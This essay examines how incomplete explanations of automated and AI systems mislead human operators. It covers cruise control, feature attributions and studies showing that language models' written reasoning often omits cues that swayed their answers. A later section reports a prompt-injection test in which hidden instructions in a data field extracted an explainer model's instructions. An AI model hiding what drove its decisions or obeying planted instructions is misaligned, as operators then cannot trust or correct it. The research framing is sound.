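# How incomplete explanations of AI systems lead operators to wrong mental models and poor interventions

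## Operators, explanations and mental models

Many automated systems run by themselves most of the time but still need a person, the operator, to watch them. The operator may be a driver using cruise control, a pilot using an autopilot or a worker in a chemical plant's control room. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this work supervisory control. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985) describes the job as monitoring the system to detect, diagnose and compensate for its failures. An intervention is anything the operator does to override, correct, stop or take over from the system.

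Operators seldom understand a system the way its engineers do. They have a manual, some training, a display and, with some AI systems, a reason that the system itself generates. These are all explanations, meaning anything that tells the operator how the system works or why it did something. Operators use explanations and experience to build a mental model, an internal picture of the system that they use to predict what it will do and to choose their actions. A mental model may be adequate for years of normal operation. Its flaws become apparent in an anomaly, a situation in which the system or its surroundings depart from normal operation and the system may not cope.

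### How adaptive cruise control works

Adaptive cruise control is a good example because its basic rule is short. The driver sets a speed and a gap. The car holds the speed while the lane ahead is clear and slows to hold the gap when its sensors detect a slower vehicle in the lane. It never exceeds the set speed to close the gap. Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, a page from an owner's manual, defines the gap as the time the car would take to reach the present position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. A two-second gap is therefore about 28 metres at 50 km/h and 56 metres at 100 km/h.

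The rule governs speed relative to a vehicle that the system is tracking, and some other objects ahead may have no effect on it. *CRUISE CONTROL SYSTEMS*, a manual page from the car-parts and service brand Mopar, lists pedestrians, oncoming vehicles and stationary objects among the things the system does not react to. Honda's *About Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) with Low Speed Follow* warns that the car may not stop in time if the vehicle in front stops quickly.

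Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes what happens when the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle. Below about 30 km/h, the cruise control brakes. Above that speed, it ignores the stationary vehicle and accelerates towards the stored speed, so the driver has to brake. For example, a car following another at 90 km/h with a stored speed of 110 km/h would speed up towards the stationary vehicle. A driver who has learned in town traffic that the car stops behind stationary vehicles has therefore learned a rule that holds only at low speed.

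The cruise control in that car is working as designed, and unless some other part of the car raises an alarm, the driver's own expectations are the only safeguard. Researchers call a failure silent when the system gives the operator no warning of it. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, used the term for automation that stopped working during a simulator drive without a take-over warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied a worse kind, in which the car keeps driving but has either not detected a hazard or planned a path into it, and issues no take-over request. It probably could not issue one, because the system that would have to raise the alarm is the one that missed the hazard. Most research has dealt with failures that come with a warning, although Wang and colleagues think silent ones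 like these are probably more common in partly automated cars.

### Two kinds of mental model

The term "mental model" is known for being vague, a problem Rouse and Morris raised in 1985. They wrote that, used loosely, it is just another word for knowledge, and that research on it might show only that people have to know something to do their tasks. They defined a mental model by its purpose, as whatever enables a person to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They conceded that this did not entirely solve the problem, but the definition does give researchers specific abilities to look for. For someone supervising a machine, the ability to predict what it will do matters most.

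Rouse and Morris cite the psychologist Donald Norman, who found that people's understanding of devices is messy, incomplete and indistinct. A mental model can also cover more than how a device works. In ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues recount that they had defined a mental model as an understanding of how something works. A field study of eight petrochemical panel operators led them to expand the definition to include how it fails and the workarounds.

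The distinction between functional and structural models is directly relevant to anomalies. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) describe functional models as covering how to use a system, and structural models as covering how and why it works. In their study of an internet radio service, all participants learned how to set up a station and were told that it would play music by similar artists. Half also learned that the software judged similarity by weighing the words people use to describe artists. This half had the basis for a structural model, while the others had the basis for a functional one.

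In the car, a functional model covers which stalk sets the speed and the fact that the brake pedal cancels the system. A structural model adds that the car's speed depends on a tracked vehicle, and that some rule decides what qualifies as one. A driver with only the functional model is fine on an ordinary day. But the question of what happens when the tracked vehicle moves away will hardly occur to someone who does not know that the car is tracking anything. Kulesza and colleagues make the same point with a computer that will not power on: knowing how to use it is no help in fixing it. (A driver can also learn "it may not brake for stopped vehicles" by rote, as a fact about the system's limits, without any structural model behind it.)

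### Soundness and completeness

Explanations can fall short in soundness or completeness, two terms that Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) borrowed from formal logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the underlying system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of that system the explanation describes ("the whole truth").

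Designers can choose how complete and how sound an explanation is separately. The music recommender that Kulesza and colleagues built worked partly by finding listeners with similar taste. An explanation that mentions only some of those listeners is less complete, though everything it says may be true. Presenting the software as a few simple rules, when it really adds up weighted features, makes an explanation less sound, regardless of how much of the system it covers.

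The sentence "the car keeps your chosen gap to the vehicle it is tracking, up to your set speed" is sound but very incomplete. A long booklet that covers every sensor, mode and known limit would be nearly complete, but it would be unsound on one point if it described braking as a simple switch at a fixed distance when the real controller also takes closing speed into account.

The first sort of explanation is harder to catch because every sentence in it is true. A driver can still read it and wrongly conclude that the car brakes for whatever is in front. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something about the system, whether or not what remains is true. Practically every real explanation is incomplete in this sense. Tesla, for example, ends its list of conditions that can interfere with cruise control with a warning that the list is not exhaustive. An omission matters if the operator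 will need the missing information.

### From the explanation to the intervention

The claim that an omission caused a bad intervention involves four separate claims. The table lists them for a driver who has received only the one-sentence explanation of cruise control and now encounters the stationary vehicle.

| Link | In the car | What would confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the operator reads or hears | The car keeps a gap; not a word about stationary vehicles | A comparison of the manual, training and display with the system's real behaviour, plus evidence that the driver took them in |
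| What the operator infers | "It brakes for whatever is in front" | The driver's answers, before any anomaly, to questions about how the system works |
| What the operator expects in the anomaly | That the car is about to brake | A prediction at that moment, for instance while the experimenter freezes the simulator |
| What the operator does | Waits, then brakes late | Recordings of pedals, steering and gaze |

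The first and last links are fairly easy to observe, but the middle two are inside someone's head. To measure the second link, Kulesza and colleagues (2012) used six scenario questions. Each described a goal and offered four actions, and participants also reported how many of the four they could rule out. A right answer counted +1 and a wrong one −1, multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4, so totals ran from −24 to +24. The lowest score therefore goes to someone who is certain and always wrong. Scoring confident errors below unsure ones suits supervision well, because an unsure driver may at least stay ready to brake.

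Good answers on a questionnaire do not establish the fourth link, however. Rouse and Morris mention studies in which process-control operators explained what they would do in a given situation and then did something else. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Inferring a belief from an action is also unreliable. A driver who brakes late may have expected the car to brake, or may have been looking at the radio. More generally, Rouse and Morris note that a correct model of a system is in a sense unique, but there are infinitely many incorrect ones, and several may predict the same behaviour.

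In an experiment that Rouse and Morris praise, Kessel and Wickens had some participants train by controlling a system by hand and others by monitoring an automatic controller. When everyone then had to monitor, those with manual training did better. Kessel and Wickens inferred that the two groups had formed different mental models. The inference may well be right, but the experiment showed only that the type of training affected performance. Much of the evidence on explanations also lacks a direct measure of mental models, which leaves room for other accounts of the results.

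The causal claim also needs a comparison group of operators who receive the missing fact and then face the same anomaly. If they act better than the first group, the omission mattered. If their answers and predictions before the anomaly also differed from the first group's, the omission probably mattered because it led the first group to a wrong mental model.

### From conventional automation to AI

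Much of the research on these questions concerns conventional automation, in which engineers wrote the rules. The case for applying it to AI is that the operator's role has not changed much. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that the old difficulties remain as long as people have to work with a system and correct its deficiencies, however the system produces its behaviour. Operators still lose track of the situation while the machine does the work. Endsley suggests, in what she calls the "automation conundrum", that better AI could even make this worse, because the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

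That is a good argument for carrying over findings about people, but a weaker one for findings about explanations, because what there is to explain in a learned system differs from what there is to explain in a rule-based one.

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) states the purpose of a specification using Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's formula D, S ⊨ R. If assumptions D about the environment hold, a machine that meets specification S will satisfy requirement R. For cruise control, R might be that the car does not hit anything, S that it holds a gap to the vehicle it tracks, and D that the driver will brake for stationary vehicles. If the driver does not know this, D is false and R fails, even though the machine meets its specification. Whoever writes the manual can in principle read S and D and decide what to leave out.

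With machine learning, much of S is missing. The system's behaviour comes from data, and it depends on assumptions about the training data and the operating environment that nobody may have written down. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that safety requirements for such systems rarely arrive as complete formal specifications. The usual "V-model" of development goes from requirements down to components and then back up through tests at each level. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks this model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. A cruise-control manual can omit a limit that the engineers know about, but a manual for a learned system may omit one that no one has found yet. Endsley notes that even developers are often unaware of which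 features of a situation their system is using. Without a full description of the system to compare an explanation with, it is hard even to measure how complete the explanation is.

The other difference is that the system may change after the operator has learned it. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA worries learning AI may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and original safety. Fixed systems also change whenever the maker issues an update, and this is not unique to AI. Tesla cautions that its cruise control may not operate exactly as the manual describes, depending on the software version and other factors. But an engineer who edits a rule knows which rule changed, whereas retraining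 can cause errors in new situations while removing old ones, without leaving any such record.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has correctly learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so her mental model is no longer correct.

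In one experiment, paid online workers played a game in which they decided, 150 times, whether to accept an AI's label for an object or pay for a guaranteed correct answer. The AI started at 80% accuracy, with errors confined to objects with particular visible features, and an update halfway through raised its accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced errors on objects that the AI had previously labelled correctly, the workers scored lower than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn where it failed. An equally accurate update that added no new errors raised their scores. The game was artificial, the AI's errors followed a very regular pattern, and performance settled again after the disruption, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what would happen in hospitals.

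The same paper has evidence that such updates are common. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

C(old, new) = (cases both get right) / (cases the old one got right)

A compatibility score of 1 means that the new classifier makes no errors on cases the old one got right. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit default and death in hospital. The larger training set improved overall performance every time, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, a user who had learned exactly when the old classifier was right would have found the new one wrong in 60% of those cases.

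## What explanations leave out

Even without a full description of a system, anyone can check an explanation against the fairly short list of questions an operator needs answered during an anomaly. The table covers seven such questions, using an invented controller in a chemical plant as the example. The controller scores the risk that a reactor will overheat and cuts the feed to the reactor when the score goes above 0.80.

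| Question | A fact the explanation might omit | What the operator then cannot do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which inputs does it use? | Coolant flow is one of them | Suspect the coolant sensor when the controller acts oddly |
| How does it combine them? | A high coolant reading offsets a high temperature | Work out why a hot reactor has not led to a cut |
| Where are its limits? | Its engineers tuned it for full production, and it is unreliable during start-up | Decide to run the start-up by hand |
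| How sure is it? | Scores of 0.81 and 0.99 produce the same message | Tell a borderline decision from a clear one |
| What state is it in? | It went into standby after a power dip | Notice that nothing is controlling the feed |
| What will it do next? | It restores the feed after ten minutes | Prepare for the feed to come back |
| How does one override it? | A manual valve setting lasts only until the next control cycle | Make the intervention last |

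An operator who knows the inputs and how the controller combines them has a structural mental model. To override the controller, the operator needs only a functional model, which is knowledge of what the controller will do next. In principle, the operator could work this out from a good structural model, though perhaps not in the two minutes available.

Some of these answers go out of date much faster than others. The list of inputs stays the same until somebody updates the software, so it can go in a manual. The controller's state, certainty and next action can change within a minute, so only a display can show their current values. An operator with excellent documentation and a poor display may know how the controller works but not know that it is in standby.

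### Manuals and displays

Gaps in manuals come largely from editing. An engineer may know of eighty conditions in which the controller works badly, but an editor will reasonably refuse to put eighty warnings at the front of the book. Editors tend to keep what most readers need on most days, so facts that matter only in anomalies are more likely to be cut. Sometimes such a fact remains in an appendix but is missing from the page the operator reads. Training courses and quick-reference cards are often based on the shortened version and omit still more.

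Display space and operators' time are limited, so designers use one indicator for several system states. Suppose a green light correctly shows that a car's cruise control is on. The light looks the same whether or not the car is tracking another vehicle, so it leaves out information that may determine whether the car brakes.

A display can also omit a quantity that the operator could calculate from what it shows. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, put reasoning models in the operator's position in a simulated chemical plant. These are language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. Before each decision, software summarized the plant's condition for the model. For every safety limit, the summary gave the remaining margin and the projected time until the plant reached the limit. For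 production targets, it gave only the target and the measured value.

When the target for the product's composition dropped from 54 to 40 mol% (per cent of molecules), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 took no action in any of three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 mol% off target. Alhazmi then added the difference between target and measurement to the summary given to the model, and in three new runs the model reduced the average error to 0.2 mol%. When a disturbance accompanied the same change of target, the model corrected the composition even with the shorter summary. A person might well have done the subtraction unprompted, so the result may not carry over to human operators. The comparison is still clean, because the model, the plant and the measurement noise were the same with both summaries.

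### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. In a common form, it starts from a base value, which is the system's average output, and adds a positive or negative contribution for each input:

output = base value + sum of the contributions

Suppose the plant controller has a base value of 0.20 and a current score of 0.85, so it has just cut the feed. The contributions are:

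| Input | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Reactor temperature | +0.30 |
| Reactor pressure | +0.20 |
| Feed rate | +0.10 |
| Impurities in the feed | +0.08 |
| Coolant flow | −0.03 |

They add up to 0.65, which takes the score from 0.20 to 0.85. To save space, the display shows only the top two. Ignoring signs, the contributions total 0.71, of which the display hides 0.21, or about 30%. (Keeping the signs would make the hidden part look smaller, at 0.15, because coolant flow partly cancels the other two.)

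Temperature and pressure alone bring the score to only 0.70, which is below the threshold. An operator who added up the displayed numbers would conclude that the controller should not have cut the feed. Many displays would hide even this shortfall by rescaling the two shares to 60% and 40%.

The omission becomes more serious if a sensor fails. A contribution can be small because the input has little weight, or because the input happens to be close to its usual value. If the controller is linear, then:

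contribution = weight × (reading − average reading)

Suppose coolant flow averages 50 m³/h, currently reads 51 and has a weight of −0.03 per m³/h. Its contribution is −0.03, the smallest of the five inputs and too small to be displayed. If the sensor then fails and sticks at 70, the contribution becomes −0.03 × 20 = −0.60, larger in magnitude than any other input's. The score falls to 0.28, and the controller may restore the feed to a reactor that is as hot as before.

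The display would then list coolant flow first, so the operator would at least learn that it is an input. But the operator would learn this late, and coolant flow would look like a reason to restore the feed rather than a sign of a broken sensor. If the sensor instead freezes at 51, coolant flow's contribution stays at −0.03 however far the true flow drops, and the display never shows it.

Finding how much an input could matter requires a different calculation that covers its sensor's whole range. If the coolant sensor can read from 0 to 100 m³/h, its contribution can be as large as 1.5 in either direction, five times temperature's current contribution.

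### Stand-in models and counterfactuals

Another approach is to explain a complicated system with a simpler stand-in model, such as a few rules that imitate its behaviour. The usual measure of a stand-in is its fidelity, the share of test cases in which the two models give the same output:

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

Here f is the real system, g is the stand-in, and x₁ to xₙ are the test cases. The bracket is 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ.

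Measured fidelity depends heavily on the choice of test cases. Suppose the rule "it cuts the feed when the reactor is above 160 °C" stands in for the plant controller, and the plant has records of 10,000 hours, 50 of them abnormal. The rule matches the controller in 9,900 of the 9,950 normal hours and 10 of the 50 abnormal ones, so its fidelity is 99.1% overall but 20% in abnormal hours. A developer who tested it only on normal hours would report 99.5% and could not tell from that test that the rule usually fails in abnormal ones.

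A stand-in model can easily leave out an input and still match the controller it explains when inputs move together in normal operation. If a hot reactor nearly always has high pressure too, a rule based on temperature alone will match a controller that uses both, and the developer has no reason to keep pressure in the stand-in. A leak can then lower the pressure while the reactor stays hot, and the rule stops matching the controller. Similarly, a driver who learned in town traffic that a Volvo stops behind stationary vehicles has a stand-in model that is very accurate below about 30 km/h but may not hold at higher speeds.

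A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have led to a different output. Suppose each degree of temperature adds 0.03 to the plant controller's score. If the reactor had been 2 °C cooler, the score would have been 0.79 and the controller would not have cut the feed. An extra 2 m³/h of coolant would also have prevented the cut, as would a reactor one degree cooler with an extra 1 m³/h. Each of these explanations is correct but leaves out the others. An algorithm that looks for the smallest numerical change may also choose one that the operator cannot make.

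Researchers can at least test counterfactuals. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in language models and then edits the input to see what caused it. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. The original names had evidently caused most of the errors. The researchers are still cautious about the explanations their system writes, because many are probably partly wrong or miss other important causes.

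They also tested three tools that read a model's internal activity. A second AI model had to predict whether a given edit would change the first model's behaviour, and none of the tools helped it predict better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. For one tool, the researchers also checked whether the output explicitly said that the feature affected the behaviour, and it did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. In terms of the seven questions, the output covered the inputs but not how the system uses them.

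### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary prose, with no fixed limit on how many inputs it mentions. The best-known form is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. But this text is also an output of the model, and it may omit what led to the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but did not mention the lookup table.

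Barez and colleagues attribute such omissions partly to the many computations a model runs in parallel. It may reach an answer by several routes at once, while a written account generally follows one. This also explains why deleting a step from the written reasoning often doesn't change the answer. The evidence comes mainly from smaller models, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not apply perfectly to larger ones.

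Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, apply the distinction between soundness and completeness to such explanations. They illustrate incompleteness with an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age, and any one of them would have seemed reasonable on its own, but none mentioned gender as a reason in 100 trials of each version.

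Planting a cue is a more direct way to find omissions. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue suggests, and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the cue:

acknowledgement rate = (switches with the cue acknowledged) / (all switches to the cue's answer)

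In 2025, researchers at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning acknowledged a cue that had influenced their answers. According to Barez and colleagues, the rates were about 25% for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) adds that in those tests, reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. A long explanation may therefore still be incomplete.

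Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using six kinds of cue. The models switched to the cue's answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's was 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the gap probably arose because the new cues were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly.

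Young classified the same responses in two ways to measure how often models acknowledged an expert's opinion. The rate was 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and 97.3% with a combination of keyword matching and a panel of three other models. The exact rates deserve little weight. Luo and colleagues found much lower ones in two small recent models, 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B, with cues as casual as a user saying they liked one of the options.

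It also matters which parts of a model's output the operator can read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning text with the final answer in 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading cue. In 55.4% of them, words related to the cue appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed the cue 819 times and never mentioned it in its answers. The keywords included "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which can easily appear by chance in a long text, so the true share of reasoning that acknowledged the cue may be lower. Either way, an operator who sees only the answer would usually miss the cue. Some newer commercial models show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, which can leave out more.

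Researchers dispute what these tests measure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a missing cue may show only that the explanation is incomplete, since prose has to compress what the model did. They had three small models answer each question many times. When the cue was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4b-it but below 50% for two Llama models. For less conversational cues, such as an answer hidden in metadata, extra attempts hardly raised that chance. They also found that in many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it left out the cue.

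Zaman and Srivastava are probably right that researchers have been too quick to dismiss such reasoning as made up after the fact. But that doesn't help an operator much, because an operator reads one explanation, not sixteen. If the cue it leaves out is a faulty sensor reading, it matters little whether the rest is true.

Anthropic describes the written reasoning of a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a good reflection of its subsequent behaviour. That would help an operator predict what the system will do next, but the reasoning could still omit a cue that influenced the decision.

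Luo and colleagues' remedy changes the answer to fit the explanation. It removes from the question everything the first explanation did not cite as a reason, then asks the model again. In the nursing example, this removes gender from the question, so it can no longer affect the choice. In the cue tests, the correlation between how much something influenced the answer and how often the explanation cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. This works well for information that should never have affected the answer, but operators would not want a plant controller to disregard coolant flow just because an explanation left it out.

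### Language models that explain another system

Operators may also read a language model's explanation of a separate controller's actions. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested this arrangement with a software agent that tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimates and its action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action. The researchers tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini, all fairly old by 2026, and found three types of failure.

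Raval and colleagues added a false 600 MW to the demand readings for ten steps in a row, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 MW, or about 0.9% of grid capacity. None of the 30 explanations flagged anything unusual. In one of them, GPT-4o described the agent's response to a false reading of 52,780 MW as routine. That reading was 480 MW above the forecast of 52,300 MW, and the agent's average error on good data was about 403 MW, so a person with the same numbers might not have noticed anything either. The researchers tried only one size of error and did not compare the explainers with a simple statistical alarm, so they do not claim that the models would miss larger errors.

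The second type was justifying wrong actions. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's own planner had rated an opposite action as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 such actions, and Gemini justified 19 of 20. The explanations contained correct numbers and described the wrong actions as saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast, but left out that a better option had been available.

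The model had been asked why the agent chose its action, which implies that there was a good reason. It had also been told to focus on practical implications and leave out the mathematics. Raval and colleagues consider these instructions realistic, but they treat the rates as upper bounds and have not tried a neutral question. They also kept no clear record of how they selected the 20 cases, which makes the percentages hard to generalise.

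For the third type, the researchers hid instructions in a text field that accompanied the demand readings. With all three models, an attacker could use this field to extract information from the explainer's instructions. Other attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, worked on some models but not others. They did not record enough about the number of attempts to calculate success rates.

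They say they ran no study with operators, who might believe these explanations or see through them. They suggest that even a study with about ten participants would help to find out which. The failures are in the text of the explanations, and any effect on operators' mental models or interventions remains an assumption.

In Alhazmi's simulated plant, the model acted on its own diagnosis. One scenario began with an imbalance in the composition of the reactants, which Claude Sonnet-5, set to low reasoning effort, misdiagnosed as valve stiction (a sticking valve). It switched on some protective controls and repeatedly adjusted the plant's settings. An automatic check approved every action, but the imbalance persisted. After 11.6 hours, the level in one vessel reached its upper limit and the safety system shut the plant down.

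At high reasoning effort, the same model under the same conditions identified the imbalance, switched on the controls that corrected it and kept the plant running for the full 48 hours. Alhazmi presents this as a single case. In each of the 15 runs that would have ended in a shutdown without intervention, the high-effort version named the true cause at least once.

No human operator took part, but a supervisor who read "valve stiction" on a screen would have had a specific, plausible reason to inspect a valve. The model had to output one of twelve listed diagnoses. A single label omits the model's confidence and any other causes that would fit the same readings.

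## How people fill in what they were not told

Operators who read an incomplete explanation usually form beliefs about the parts it omits, and those beliefs can be false even if everything they read was true. Most experiments on this have tested members of the public on low-stakes tasks, such as listening to recommended music. These experiments are better evidence of what mistakes people make than of how often trained operators would make them.

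### Assuming that the system knows more than it does

In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues tested their distinction between soundness and completeness with a two-stage music recommender. It first searched the records of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose taste was closest to the participant's, and picked 20 artists those users listened to. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo, loudness and energy, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

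The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old and had no background in computer science. Each received one of four randomly assigned versions of a set of paper explanations, which they could consult while listening to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it.

| Soundness / completeness | Account of how the system chose the song | Similar listeners shown | System's certainty | Flow chart of the whole process |
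| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High / high | The real method, with a sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium / medium | One tree that imitates the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| High / low | The real method, with a sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Low / high | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also received the same list of the song features that the recommender could use, and that list was complete.

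The researchers scored each mental model by subtracting the number of incorrect statements a participant made from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Most of the people who got the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with high soundness and high completeness. High soundness with low completeness produced some of the worst mental models. People with the high-soundness sheets expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others.

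The eight people in the two high-completeness groups averaged 5.5 mentions of features that the recommender used and 4.6 mentions of features that it did not use. The other nine averaged 4.3 and 6.3, so most of their mentions were of features that it did not use.

Every participant, including those with the fullest explanations, at some point assumed the recommender had information it lacked, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One woman had read the list of features several times before she asked whether the computer had access to the lyrics. The researcher would not answer, so she read the list again and decided the computer probably did not.

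A complete list of a system's inputs rules out other inputs only for a reader who believes the list is complete. When the researchers asked whether the explanations included every important detail, the average answer was 13 on a scale that ran to 21 ("always"), and 18 in the group whose explanations were high in both soundness and completeness. Many participants evidently thought there was more to the system than they could see, and they probably assumed it used what they would have listened for themselves. A nurse could make the same mistake with an alarm system by assuming it takes a patient's medication into account because she would.

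Participants also had trouble telling what was wrong with their explanations. Those who received the single-feature rule gave the three lowest trust ratings, so they noticed a problem. But they rated their explanations as slightly more sound than complete, when the opposite was true.

The study was small and qualitative, with four or five people in each group, so a difference of one or two mentions could easily be chance. The more complete versions also added several things at once, so the study cannot show which of them helped, though it was probably not the certainty figures, which only two participants mentioned. No participant was a trained operator or had to intervene in anything. The finding about imaginary inputs is more reliable than the comparison between groups because it held for all 17 participants.

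### Reading too much into a true statement

People also extend a true statement to matters it does not cover. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often this happens with four common types of explanation for AI predictions. Their participants were 200 crowd workers in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The workers saw predictions of whether a person was at high risk of a chronic disease, based on seven measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

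One explanation was a bar chart of feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much the model relies on them overall. Another was a decision surface, which plotted how one person's prediction would change as two of the inputs varied. The third was a counterfactual, and the last was the model itself, shown as a decision tree or as an equation with its coefficients. Both models were simple enough to inspect directly, so the researchers could make sure that all the explanations were true, which meant any false belief had to come from the reader.

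For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement but not the other, which was on a related matter, so the right answer to that other statement was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows how much BMI and insulin matter but not in which direction, so it cannot establish that raising them would raise the predicted risk. Similarly, a decision surface for BMI and glucose does not show that these are the two most influential inputs. The researchers had picked the plot's two inputs at random from those the model used.

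Xuan and colleagues report the exact share of correct answers to the second type of statement only for counterfactuals. The approximate figures for the others come from their regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
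| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

On three of the four explanations, participants recognised what they could not know less often than the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random. Participants who did well on statements that the explanations settled did no better than others on statements that the explanations left open. When the explanation was the bar chart or the model itself, those who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

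The quiz format may explain some of this. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average, perhaps because people taking a test feel they should give a definite answer. A worker who guesses "true" in an online survey may not believe it firmly enough to act on it in a real decision.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people over-interpret explanations. It comes from four types of explanation, each with its own statements, which may have differed in difficulty. On what the explanations left open, the regression finds no significant difference between the model itself and either of the two easy explanations. Only counterfactuals differ significantly, and participants found those hard to understand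 and short on detail, which may have made them more careful.

### Taking a list of causes for the whole list

During an anomaly, an operator often needs to know what could have gone wrong, and a manual or display may list possible causes. A fault tree shows such a list as a diagram, with a branch for each group of causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied what happens when some branches are missing.

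The tree showed possible reasons a car won't start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief (such as vandalism) and "all other problems". One group of participants used it to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked the branches for the starting system, ignition system and mischief.

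People who saw the full tree put 39% of failures under those three branches and 7.8% under "all other problems". The second group's tree lacked the three branches, so they should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there. They assigned most of the difference to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The researchers also tested 29 professional mechanics. Those who saw the full tree put 6% under "all other problems". Those who saw the shortened tree put 21.5% there, when they should have put 44.1%. The mechanics therefore moved about 41% of the missing probability to that category, compared with 16% for the other participants. Expertise helped a good deal, but the mechanics still underestimated what the diagram had left out.

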